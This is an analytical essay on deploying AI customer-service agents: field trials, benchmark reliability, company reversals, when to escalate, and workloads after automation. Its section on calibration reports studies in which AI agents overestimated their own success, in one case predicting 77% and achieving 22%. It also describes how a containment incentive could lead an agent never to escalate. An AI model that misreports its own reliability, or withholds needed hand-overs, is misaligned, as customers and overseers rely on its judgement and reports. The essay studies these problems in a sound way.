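It is useful to distinguish between gathering information from willing people and persuading unwilling ones. An applicant wants the interviewer to have the information, whereas a late borrower would often prefer not to have the conversation. But these two experiments cannot establish that AI is good at the first task and bad at the second, because their technology also differed. The interviewer used a language model from 2025, and the debt caller chose among scripts. A current voice agent might close much of the gap in debt collection.

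Comparing borrowers who dealt with the same software gives a better indication of whether persuasion was the problem. Among small debts that stayed with the AI, its shortfall eventually fell to about two points for borrowers with the best credit scores, who may have needed only a reminder, but it kept growing for a month for those with the worst scores. That supports the persuasion explanation. The randomised experiment fits it less well, because early AI calls did the largest lasting damage among borrowers with good scores.

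Selling falls between the two tasks, because a shopper is interested but has not decided. In a 2019 experiment that Choi and colleagues discuss, AI callers persuaded customers to renew a loan as often as proficient workers did, but their success rate fell by about 80% when they began by saying they were AI. The job applicants also knew they were talking to an AI, and only one in 20 interviews ended because of it. People may object less when they want something from the conversation, or they may have become more used to AI since 2019.

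A newer trial found that AI sold about as well as people did. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports an experiment on 100 websites between May and September 2026 with Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Twenty of the sites also had staff answering a live chat. Among visitors who used the chat while staff were on duty, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo went on to buy, book or become a qualified lead, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to a person. Javo passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 7%, or about 0.8 percentage points if the margin is relative, like the trial's other effects. Each conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a person.

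Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo, and the comparison also has a weakness. The study randomly assigned which chat each visitor was offered, but the conversion figures cover only visitors who used the chat. Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant, so visitors who dislike AI may not have used it, and the figures would omit any sales lost as a result. Its greeting also popped up after 25 seconds on some pages, whereas the human chat kept each site's usual design. The people who talked to Javo may therefore have differed from those who talked to staff. Comparing sales among all visitors offered each kind of chat would avoid this problem. Tannenbaum makes that kind of comparison between Javo and no chat, which is a weak baseline, and finds 10% more revenue per visitor with Javo.

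The trial also used text, so it cannot show whether a current voice agent would do as well on the phone. Some recent experiments do not test replacement. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), for example, is about AI agents in Alibaba's customer service working with people who can intervene.

Most service calls involve both tasks. The customer with the missing shelves is eager to explain what happened, which suits an AI, but has to be persuaded to accept the charge if it stands. On a health line, a worker may need to talk a reluctant caller into going to hospital, and a shortfall like the debt callers' would have much more serious consequences there than an unpaid instalment. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports Jabarian's view that today's voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. Much first-tier work fits that description,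 but only while the caller's problem stays within the structure.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Field experiments report averages, which do not show whether two customers with the same problem would get the same result. Benchmarks can show this because researchers can run the same case repeatedly. The best-known for service work is the τ-bench (tau-bench) family from Sierra, a company that sells AI customer service agents. A language model plays a customer of an airline, shop or phone company, and the AI agent has to follow the company's policy and correctly update its database. The agent passes only if the database is correct at the end, however well it handled the conversation.

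The usual score, Pass^1, is the share of attempts that succeed. Pass^k is the probability that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed, as *DuplexWorld* (2026), a newer benchmark for voice agents, explains. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, then

Pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

An AI that succeeds on 99% of attempts would succeed on all eight of eight attempts 92% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a single conversation in which eight steps must all go right.

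Independence is a strong assumption, however. Some tasks are harder than others, and if the agent's chance of success on task *i* is *pᵢ*, then over *m* tasks

Pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + pₘ^k) / m.

An agent that always succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other ten has a Pass^1 and a Pass^8 of 90%. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest also has a Pass^1 of 90%, but its Pass^8 is about 58%. The 43% is therefore the lowest Pass^8 possible for an agent with a 90% average.

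These agents need different treatment. Once a company has identified the ten impossible tasks, it can send them to people, but until then the agent fails every customer who has one of those problems. Erratic failures are harder to deal with, because an agent may pass a test one day and fail the identical case the next. A customer who calls once cares mainly about Pass^1. Pass^k matters more to a company that wants to treat customers equally or rely on a test it ran only once.

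In March 2026, Sierra released τ-Knowledge, a benchmark in which an AI agent must find the relevant rules in a large collection of company documents. According to Sierra, GPT-5.2, the best model then available, passed 25.5% of tasks on the first attempt and 9.3% on all four of four attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have passed only 0.4% on all four, so it evidently handled some tasks reliably and failed others almost every time. Even so, after one success, the chance that the next three attempts would also succeed was only about 36%. Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. When Sierra supplied them, the model's first-attempt score rose only to about 40%.

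OpenAI has released several stronger models since, and Sierra says the scores have shifted. Leading models were already passing more than 80% of tasks at the first attempt on the older airline, retail and telecoms tests. Three models scored 89% to 91% on such tasks before Wu and colleagues tested them with misguided customers, so 90% is a realistic success rate for a good agent on a well-documented job. Tasks in which the customer must also do something are harder. DuplexWorld reports that scores in an earlier test fell by 18 to 25 points when agents had to guide a customer through the steps instead of carrying them out alone.

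Speech adds further problems, although the published figures go out of date quickly. In March, *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 service tasks. The agents completed 31% to 51% with clear audio and 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents, while GPT-5, using its reasoning mode, completed 85% in text. By May, Barres, one of the benchmark's creators, was reporting that voice agents had closed most of the gap to text models that do not reason before answering, a lower bar than GPT-5's 85%.

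An AI can be more consistent than 131 recruiters in what it asks and still be unreliable at finishing a task. The drop in τ-Knowledge scores over repeated attempts is therefore compatible with the interview experiment, where consistency was the AI's main strength. If the AI phrases an interview question badly or misses one topic in 14, the recruiter can still learn a lot from the rest of the transcript, but a flight change fails unless it leaves the right booking in the database.

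The scores also lack a human baseline. A tired call-centre worker is unlikely to handle the same case correctly eight times out of eight, and the 111 clinicians disagreed with one another about similar patients. A company could measure one by giving its staff the same simulated cases, which would cost far less than a field trial.

### What companies did next

Companies have made staffing decisions without waiting for such comparisons, and two have publicly changed course. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, which it described as the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported 25% fewer repeat enquiries and customer satisfaction on a par with its human agents'. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much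 on cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, reversed itself faster. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the workers keep them.

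Neither story shows that AI cannot do the work, though newspapers have used both as evidence that it can't. The bank misjudged how many calls people would still have to answer, and it published nothing to show whether the bot gave customers good answers or annoyed them into ringing back. Klarna's case does concern quality, but the evidence is one executive's judgement, and the company's early figures suggested the opposite. Those figures did not come from a controlled comparison, and repeat enquiries also fall when customers give up.

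A survey by the research firm Gartner suggests that large staff cuts are uncommon. Gibson (2026), in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, reports that 21% of 275 service leaders said their organisations had reduced human staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. About 7% had rehired people after earlier reductions, and 11% planned to. If all those that rehired were among the 21%, about a third of the organisations that cut staff have already taken some back. Gartner's analysts blame companies that cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do, before it had done it.

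The survey can't show how well AI served customers. An organisation may cut staff even though the AI is worse, because it saves more in wages than it loses in sales, or rehire even though the AI is good, because business has grown. The 79% that reported no cuts aren't evidence that AI failed either, since 45% of the leaders had frozen hiring. In a centre that loses a fifth of its staff every year, as the typical one in the survey by Holman and colleagues did, a complete freeze would shrink the workforce by about 28% in 18 months without any announced cuts, which is more than the average reduction among organisations that reported one.

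## When should an AI agent hand over to a person, and can it tell?

The number of staff a company needs alongside an AI agent depends on how many contacts the agent escalates. Escalating too often saves little money, while escalating too rarely leads to mistakes that a person would have avoided. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, worked out when an agent should escalate and tested whether language models escalate at the right times.

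### When escalating is worth the cost

Let *p* be the agent's chance of being right, *C* the cost of a wrong decision and *L* the cost of the staff time that a hand-over takes. If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p)C on average. Escalating costs *L* every time. The agent should therefore escalate when L < (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p < 1 − L/C.

Suppose a hand-over costs $6 and an error would cost $60. The agent should then act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − 6/60, or 90%. An agent with an 85% chance should hand over, because acting would lose $9 on average, more than the $6 hand-over. If an error would cost $60,000, as when a bank fails to stop a customer sending their savings to a scammer, the cut-off rises to 99.99%.

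No company can apply a 99.99% cut-off by asking the agent how sure it is. An agent that is actually right 99% of the time loses an average of $600 a case by acting, a hundred times the cost of a hand-over. By the rule of three, showing that an agent meets the cut-off would take about 30,000 cases without an error. For errors this expensive, it makes more sense to list the kinds of case that can lead to them and send every such case to a person.

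Under this rule, the agent should rarely escalate disputes over small sums. If a hand-over costs £6 and the dispute is over a £6.95 delivery charge, the agent should hand over only when its confidence is below about 14%. The cut-off also depends on whose losses count. Wrongly refusing the refund costs the customer £6.95 but costs the shop nothing, at least until the customer rings back, so a shop that counted only its own losses would never escalate such a case.

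DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the human's answer as the right one, which is too generous to a call centre. Their paper does not allow for human error, but the rule is easy to extend. If people get a share *h* of the escalated cases wrong, escalating costs L + hC, and the agent should escalate when

p < 1 − h − L/C.

If *h* is 5%, the cut-off falls from 90% to 85% for the $60 error, and from 99.99% to 94.99% for the $60,000 one. For the $60,000 error, the $6 hardly matters, so the rule is effectively to give the case to whoever is more likely to get it right. A company should measure *h* on escalated cases, since these are usually harder.

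*h* should also include customers who give up while waiting for a person. If 10% of them do, and giving up costs as much as an error, *h* rises from 5% to 14.5% and the cut-off for the $60,000 error drops to about 85.5%. As with the human baseline, the company should calculate *h* for a properly staffed queue.

### Eight models and their cut-offs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when language models escalate a decision to a person, using records of human decisions in four main areas: whether hotel guests kept or cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. With each case, the model was told how reliable a simple prediction would be, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made its own prediction and then chose whether to act on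 it or escalate. By comparing cases with different stated accuracies, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each of eight models escalated half the time.

That point ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A figure above 100% means that, on the fitted trend, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were perfect. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted the point well. For example, it was 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same maker as GPT-5-mini.

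The models had no information about costs at this stage, so none of these cut-offs was wrong in itself. But if a company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and changed nothing else, its agent might start acting on many cases it used to escalate.

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong decision was four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They also tried letting the models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model correctly chose whether to act or escalate.

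| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost information, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost information only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost information and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs is therefore worthwhile, but mainly for a model that has room to reason about them. Even then, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about one time in eight, although it was given the relevant accuracy.

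### Confidence without evidence

In a real service, the agent has to estimate for itself how likely it is to be right. It therefore needs to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. An agent that overrates its accuracy by ten points will treat an 80% chance of being right as 90%, and so act on cases it should escalate.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy statement and inferred each model's confidence from how often it still escalated. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and case type (201 of 304). GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but it was 38 points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of Wikipedia comment.

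Fine-tuning taught Qwen3.5-9B to apply the rule, but not to estimate its own chance of being right. The researchers trained it on worked examples that copied out the stated accuracy, calculated the error rate and multiplied it by the cost ratio. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on the film choices, which it had not seen in training. But when the researchers removed the accuracy statement on two of the tasks, its score fell to about 84%. It did the same arithmetic with an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, the exact figure mattered, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

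These tasks were not service calls. Each had two possible answers and, unlike most complaints, presented all its facts at once. Several of the models were small or are now old. But tests on computer tasks have found the same overconfidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated how many of 1,140 programming problems it would solve. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that better models were less overconfident. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38.

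Even 13 points is too much for a 90% cut-off. Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration by telling the model to look for bugs in the work instead of assessing it. For a service, this suggests having a second check look for reasons to escalate, rather than asking the agent whether it is confident.

A company can also supply the missing accuracy figure itself. If reviewers check a sample of contacts each week and find that the agent is right in 97% of delivery-charge cases but only 70% of disputes about damaged goods, the company can give the agent those figures or route contacts by type. This works only if the agent recognises the type. If a customer writes "you've charged me twice" about a different problem and the agent files it under duplicate payments, it will use the wrong figure, even if it applies the rule correctly.

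An AI agent can also answer a question correctly but fail to recognise that the customer needs a person. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Airbnb, among guests who had trouble getting into their accommodation. A help article may answer the guest's question, but some of these cases raise safety concerns and need a person anyway. For example, a guest locked out at midnight in an unfamiliar city may need more than correct instructions for the key box.

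### Recognising a customer in distress

The British bank NatWest has built an AI agent for customers reporting fraud, scams and disputed payments, many of whom are frightened or ashamed. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent asks questions, decides what kind of case it has and directs the customer to the right team. A separate model monitors the conversation for reasons to stop, such as a sign that the customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat. It can then direct the customer elsewhere, such as to a specialist team's phone line.

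The bank reports that in all the main hand-over situations, its system hands over more than 90% of the customers who need a person (recall), and more than 90% of its hand-overs are necessary (precision). At 90% recall, 100 of every 1,000 customers who need a person stay in the automated chat. One of them may still be on the phone to a scammer while the agent asks for the date and amount of the payment.

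These figures came from a set of trigger phrases, which are a reasonable test of whether the system reacts when a customer states a difficulty. They show much less about how it handles a customer whose only sign of distress is confused or unusually short replies. A list of phrases would also not have included William Mead's cries in the background of the 111 call.

The precision figure may not hold for real customers, because precision depends on what share of them need a hand-over. Suppose that half the test messages called for a hand-over, and the system caught 90% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. Its precision would be 90%. If only 2% of 100,000 real customers needed a hand-over, the same system would catch 1,800, miss 200 and wrongly flag 9,800 others. Its precision would be about 16%.

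That might still be worthwhile. If a missed case costs $60,000 and an unnecessary hand-over costs $6, catching one more case justifies up to 10,000 unnecessary hand-overs. A bank with these costs should accept low precision for higher recall, provided it has enough staff to take the hand-overs.

NatWest's larger test, with about 3,000 simulated customers built from phone transcripts and case records, measured how well the agent sorted cases. With GPT-5, its accuracy was 30.6% higher than that of the bank's old phone menu. This is good evidence for replacing the menu, but it doesn't show how the agent compares with a worker, who might notice distress that a phone menu can't detect. The bank also used GPT-4.1 to grade conversations. The model's yes-or-no ratings agreed with experts' at least 79% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration.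 Random ratings would agree half the time, so a company should not rely on a model like this to find the distressed customers that its agent missed.

Airbnb depends less on the agent's judgement. Separate models check for safety problems, and fixed rules send those cases to a person regardless of the main model's output. The company deliberately set the safety detector to miss fewer problems, even though this causes more false alarms. Customers can ask for a person at any point, and staff later review flagged conversations and contact the customer if necessary.

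Zhao and colleagues report that the main model made the correct escalation decision in 97.3% of about 1,000 replayed ordinary exchanges. An assistant that never escalated would score the same if only 2.7% of exchanges needed a person, so this result is not necessarily better than NatWest's 90%.

A live trial with about 2,700 customers was more informative. Under the new system, the share of replies offering to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, while the rate of actual hand-overs barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. Airbnb takes this as evidence that the system did not stop customers who needed a person from reaching one. The result is encouraging, but a similar hand-over rate could include different customers. Most of the dangerous categories made up well under 0.1% of exchanges, too few to estimate how many the system missed.

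### Gatekeepers and their rewards

An agent that can tell when to escalate may still do it too rarely if the company rewards something else. Shumsky and Pinker (2003) studied this problem in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, where a first-tier worker, the gatekeeper, diagnoses each customer's problem and then either attempts it or refers it to a specialist. The gatekeeper is less likely to solve more complex problems, so beyond some level of complexity the company would prefer a referral. But only the gatekeeper knows how complex each problem is and how good they are at solving it, so the company has to rely on what it can count, such as referrals.

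Shumsky and Pinker showed that a bonus based only on the referral rate does not always produce the best result, and that the company may also need to reward workers for the number of customers they serve. Under a bonus based only on the rate, a worker who refers the 20 hardest problems out of 100 would earn the same as one who refers the 20 rudest customers. A more able worker should usually refer fewer customers, so a company that upgrades its AI agent should expect the right referral rate to change.

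A target for the containment rate is a crude version of the referral bonus, because it rewards every contact that does not reach a person. An AI agent has no use for a bonus, but the team that writes its instructions or the supplier that trains it may receive one. Suppose a supplier earns $1 only for each contact its agent finishes alone. Each escalation then costs the supplier $1, while an error costs it nothing unless the client finds out. If errors go unnoticed, applying the escalation rule to the supplier's own costs means never escalating.

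Paying only for solved problems is better but may not be enough. *Call Center Outsourcing*, a theoretical study of contracts with outside call centres, finds that paying per resolved call can produce the right number of staff but leaves service quality below the best level. Companies that buy an AI agent and its human back-up from the same supplier may face a further problem. In the model in *Outsourcing a Two‐Level Service Process* (2012), an ideal contract exists if the client outsources only the gatekeepers or only the experts, but may not exist if it outsources both as one service.

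People respond to incentives around transferring customers more strongly than theory predicts. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, by Hathaway, Kagan and Dada (2021), reports experiments prompted by a change to incentives at an American bank's call centre. Participants who faced a financial penalty for transferring customers transferred disproportionately few. Workload also matters. *Gatekeepers at work* found that midwives in a maternity unit referred more patients to specialists when they had more patients each. An AI agent has the advantage that it should not escalate more just because it is busy, but its instructions can have the same effect as a transfer penalty, and they apply to every customer at once.

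*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the Brazilian-founded bank Nubank, acknowledges that a company can usually raise customer satisfaction by accepting a lower self-service rate, for instance by sending frustrated customers straight to a person. A better agent reduces this trade-off. Nubank's card-delivery agent beat earlier versions by 29 percentage points on self-service and by 37 points on a satisfaction score based on whether customers would recommend the service. But the bank scores AI and human conversations separately, so handing the angriest customers to a person would improve the AI's score even if they stayed angry. A company should track each customer until the case ends and count a justified escalation as a success.

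### Letting customers ask for a person

Many customers would rather avoid the gatekeeper altogether. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent service contact. Chatbots had solved the problem for 34% to 42% of those who used one, and live agents for 79% to 87%, but more than three-quarters of chatbot users had waited less than a minute. (People choose whom to contact partly by how hard their problem is, so this is not a fair comparison of ability.)

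The researchers then ran experiments in which participants chose how to be served and sat through some of their choices in real time. They could wait for a live agent who always solved the problem, or start immediately with a chatbot that might fail, in which case they still had to queue for a person. Suppose each stage takes 20 seconds. The live agent then takes 40 seconds, including the wait, and a chatbot that succeeds half the time also averages 40, because 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. Participants often refused chatbots that succeeded more than half the time, even though these would have saved them time on average.

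Participants avoided the two-stage route even when the screen did not mention chatbots or live agents, so a dislike of machines was not the main reason. They also avoided it when both routes took a fixed, known time, choosing it in about 4.4 of 11 decisions when saving time would have meant choosing it in 5.5. Uncertainty about how long service would take put them off further. In a separate test where both routes had the same two stages and the same failure rate, 51 out of 100 people chose the chatbot. Calling the first stage a chatbot reduced its use only when the waits were longer.

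When waits were long, people chose the chatbot more often if they were shown the average total time. When waits were short, they chose it more often if it told them when it could not solve a problem than if it always offered an answer. In a simulation using these results, the most effective single measure was to give customers a slightly shorter queue after the chatbot failed to solve their problem, which cut staffing costs by up to 14.7%. The participants risked only a minute or two of their time, so a customer with a missing salary payment may react more strongly.

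One bad contact can also affect later ones. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. People do not always do what they tell surveys they will do, but a company calculating the cost of an error should include the future contacts the customer will insist on having with a person.

Offering a person at every stage need not mean that everyone asks for one. *Mitigating the Negative Effects of Customer Anxiety* (Kinch and Buell, 2025) reports a field experiment on online loan applications at an American credit union. *When Self-Service Backfires* (Kinch) explains that the experiment randomly divided more than 300 applicants into three groups. One heard nothing until the decision, another received text updates, and the third received the same updates with a loan officer's phone number and an invitation to call. Among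 approved applicants, 64% of those who heard nothing took the loan, compared with 80% of those invited to call. Those who received only updates were slightly less likely to take it than those who heard nothing, apparently because the updates reminded them that somebody was judging them.

Very few customers used the chance to contact a person, so providing this reassurance took little staff time. However, the groups were small, and applicants waiting for a loan may have nothing to ask. Customers disputing a charge have a reason to call, so many more of them would probably ask for a person.

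An AI agent should offer to hand over to a person early. Research by Huang and Dootson, described by QUT, an Australian university, found that mentioning a human only after a chatbot had failed could make customers more aggressive, though the effect reversed among customers who felt highly involved in the service. Waiting also makes it harder for the person to help. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* found that staff at Alibaba were much less able to rescue a chat once the customer had become frustrated.

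A company should therefore honour a request for a person at any point, whether or not the law requires it, without having the agent first judge whether the request is justified. This protects customers from an overconfident agent only if they realise something is wrong and think to ask. To protect the others, the company still needs fixed rules about which cases go to a person, and someone to check the conversations that ended without a complaint or a request for a person.

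## What happens to the people who receive the escalations?

Whether an AI agent should hand over a case depends partly on how often human staff get such cases wrong. Automation can change that error rate by changing which cases reach the staff, how annoyed customers are by then, and how much practice new workers get. A company that measures its staff's error rate before installing an AI agent may therefore learn little about what the rate will be afterwards.

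### The Alibaba experiment

The best evidence comes from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. Taobao had about 38,000 customer service workers in 2024. They were remote gig workers who followed decision trees and earned a fee for each chat, adjusted for quality. In August 2024 Alibaba tested an AI agent with 647 of them, and *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* analyses their 680,676 text chats.

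Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to receive the AI agent on 15 August, while the other 345 kept handling every chat themselves. The researchers used records from the previous two weeks to compare how each group's results changed.

The AI agent handled only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of chats. Each of its chats was still assigned to a worker, who could watch it while dealing with other customers and take over at any time. Two monitoring programs also passed chats to the worker, one when the customer seemed frustrated and the other when the AI agent couldn't handle the request.

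Chats eligible for the AI agent became about 15% shorter. The paper's figure of 16.8% is the change in the logarithm of the duration. Customers' ratings of these chats fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, a large drop given that the average for all chats was 3.57. However, customers rated only 17% of chats.

Repeat contact within seven days followed 43% of all chats and did not clearly change. For eligible chats, it rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 5.2. When the researchers analysed the same data by the hour instead of by the day, the estimated rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. A company willing to accept a rise of at most two points could not approve this AI agent on either result.

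### Four ways a chat could go

The chats differed widely, which the averages don't show. The researchers divided the AI agent's chats by whether anyone took over and why. They then matched each one with a chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone. The paired chats had similar topics, customers and workers, and their first messages sounded equally upset and urgent. The table compares the AI agent's chats with their matches.

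| What happened | Share of the AI agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a request the AI agent couldn't handle | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker took over before any flag | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

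The technical hand-overs went well, which was also the most common outcome. Customers whose problem was too difficult for the AI agent waited longer, but they ended up as satisfied as customers who had talked to a person throughout, and they were no more likely to come back.

About two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings came from chats that nobody took over. The customers in those chats were no more likely to return with the same problem, so the researchers suspect that these customers disliked how the AI agent communicated rather than its answers. All of these chats would count as successes in a containment rate.

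The matching is based on how chats began, but the four groups depend on what happened later. Some of the frustrated customers would have become frustrated with a person too, while many of the customers they were matched with never became frustrated. The table therefore probably exaggerates the harm in those chats. It may also understate the fall in ratings where nobody took over, because those chats had gone smoothly enough not to raise an alarm.

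### Taking over late

Frustrated customers reached a person late. Workers contributed only 43% of the exchanges in these chats, compared with 65% after a technical hand-over, so the AI agent had usually handled more than half of the conversation before a worker joined. The customer had already explained the problem to the AI agent, perhaps several times, without getting it solved.

Workers also did slightly less when they took over from the AI with a frustrated customer than after a technical hand-over. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0, and took about a second longer over each reply. A language model used to assess the transcripts rated 44% of workers as proactive with frustrated customers, compared with 58% after a technical hand-over. Its scores for asking questions and offering solutions were also lower with frustrated customers, but its scores for empathy were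 similar. Workers apparently still said kind things to frustrated customers but made less effort to fix their problems.

The researchers attribute this to learned helplessness, which means giving up when effort no longer seems to make a difference. That is plausible, but a worker who joins late also has fewer questions left to ask, and an angry customer may leave before the worker can offer a solution. A difference of one message in ten is also unlikely to explain most of a drop of almost a full rating point. The delay probably mattered more. After a technical hand-over, workers only had to solve the customer's problem. Here they also had to deal with a grievance, and the decision tree probably helped less with that.

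Alibaba's pay scheme may not have helped either. Workers earned a quality bonus on chats that the AI agent could not take, but the company seems to have paid by volume alone for chats the agent could take. This can't explain why frustrated customers got less effort than others whose chats the agent had started, but it gave workers little financial reason to put effort into any of those chats.

### Somebody has to be watching

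Results were better when a worker noticed trouble before the software did. Workers usually stepped in while customers were only moderately annoyed, and the workers then put in about as much effort as they did after a technical hand-over. Ratings still fell by half a point, but repeat contact may also have fallen. Part of the benefit may come from workers being able to choose the chats they thought they could save.

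Workers need time to watch a chat if they are to take it over early, and in this experiment they had an unusually light load of AI chats. The average worker had about three chats open at once. If the AI agent was handling 5.8% of those, there was about one AI chat for every five or six workers at any moment. Even so, the software flagged more than four times as many chats as workers took over on their own initiative.

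A company that automates most of its contacts can't expect supervisors to watch each chat as closely. A supervisor with 20 AI chats open has three seconds a minute for each, barely enough to read the latest message. Supervisors would then take over early less often, and more of the angry customers would reach them late. Better software could make up for this, and a current language model may well detect irritation sooner than Alibaba's monitoring did in 2024. A company should test that on its own chats before it relies on supervisors to catch what the software misses.

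A company could instead employ people who only supervise. They might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend the whole day with customers already annoyed by the AI agent. The researchers warn that this could exhaust them, and that supervisors who no longer handle ordinary chats could lose touch with customers' problems. The experiment did not test this arrangement, because every worker with the AI agent also handled their own chats.

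### The chats the AI agent never touched

Workers with the AI agent received ratings 0.09 points higher on chats it could not take and finished those chats about 2% faster, with no change in repeat contact. They switched away from each chat slightly less often and spent six seconds less on other chats while it was open. The AI agent probably relieved them of some work, which let them give more attention to the customers in their other chats. The quality bonus also gave them a reason to spend the time on those chats.

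The gain of 0.09 was small, but it applied to 16 times as many chats as the fall of 0.41. Across all chats, ratings rose by 0.055, which was not statistically significant. The service as a whole did about as well as before and was slightly faster, but anyone who looked only at the AI agent's chats would have judged it a failure with customers.

If both effects stayed the same size, the AI agent would lower the average rating once it took more than about 18% of chats, because a 0.09 gain on 82% of chats roughly equals a 0.41 loss on 18%. The effects would probably change, since a larger share would free more of the workers' time and a newer AI agent might earn better ratings. But a trial on 6% of chats is weak evidence about automating closer to 60%, which is what most companies that want to replace their first tier have in mind.

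### Most of the contacts, half of the work

The larger the share of contacts an AI agent finishes, the more the remaining work differs from what the staff did before. Suppose a service receives 10,000 contacts a day, of which 70% are easy and take a worker 4 minutes each, and 30% are hard and take 12 minutes each. An AI agent finishes 90% of the easy contacts and 20% of the hard ones.

| | Before | After |
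|---|---|---|
| Easy contacts for staff | 7,000 | 700 |
| Hard contacts for staff | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| All contacts for staff | 10,000 | 3,100 |
| Minutes of work | 64,000 | 31,600 |
| Hard contacts as a share of the total | 30% | 77% |
| Average minutes per contact | 6.4 | 10.2 |

Contacts fall by 69%, but the work falls by only 51%. If each worker spends 320 minutes a day with customers, the service needs 200 workers before the AI is deployed and 99 after. A manager who cut staff in line with contacts would keep 62, and more than a third of the remaining work would go undone every day. Customers would wait longer for a person, and more of them would give up.

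Even 99 may be too few, because a worker who takes over has to read the customer's exchange with the AI agent and perhaps apologise for it. If that adds two minutes to each contact, the staff have 37,800 minutes of work and the saving falls to 41%. Alibaba's chats ran 10% to 50% longer when a worker took over, although that includes the time customers spent with the AI agent.

If a better AI agent finished half of the hard contacts, the staff would have 78% fewer contacts and about two-thirds less work, but 68% of the remaining contacts would still be hard.

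Automation changes the job as well as the headcount. Before automation, each worker handled 50 contacts a day, of which 15 were hard. Afterwards, each handles about 31, of which 24 are hard. Hard cases used to take up 56% of a worker's time with customers and now take up 91%. Easy calls are dull, but a password reset gives a worker some rest after an argument about a missing salary payment. Nobody plans for the loss of that rest because it was never on a schedule. If a company keeps its old handling-time target of 6.4 minutes, nearly all workers will either miss it or meet it by rushing.

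Some workers will prefer the new job, which is more interesting and might justify better pay. Others took the old job because they could manage it. A trial should measure the staff on the caseload they will have after deployment.

### Which problems go up

Sending only the hard cases to the most skilled people is an old and usually sensible arrangement. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano published a model of why organisations form what are now called knowledge hierarchies. Experts' time is scarce, and it is hard to know in advance who can solve a given problem, so less knowledgeable workers try every problem first, solve the common ones and pass the rest to someone who knows more.

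A simplified version shows how much depends on the first tier. Let *z* be the share of problems that first-tier workers solve, and *t* the time a specialist needs for each remaining problem, as a multiple of the time a worker spends on each contact. One specialist can then support

n = 1 / [t(1 − z)]

workers. If workers solve 80% of problems and a specialist needs half as long as a worker does, one specialist can support ten workers. If the workers solve 90%, the specialist can support 20, and if they solve only 60%, five. A modest improvement at the bottom therefore saves a lot of expensive time at the top, and a modest decline can swamp the specialists.

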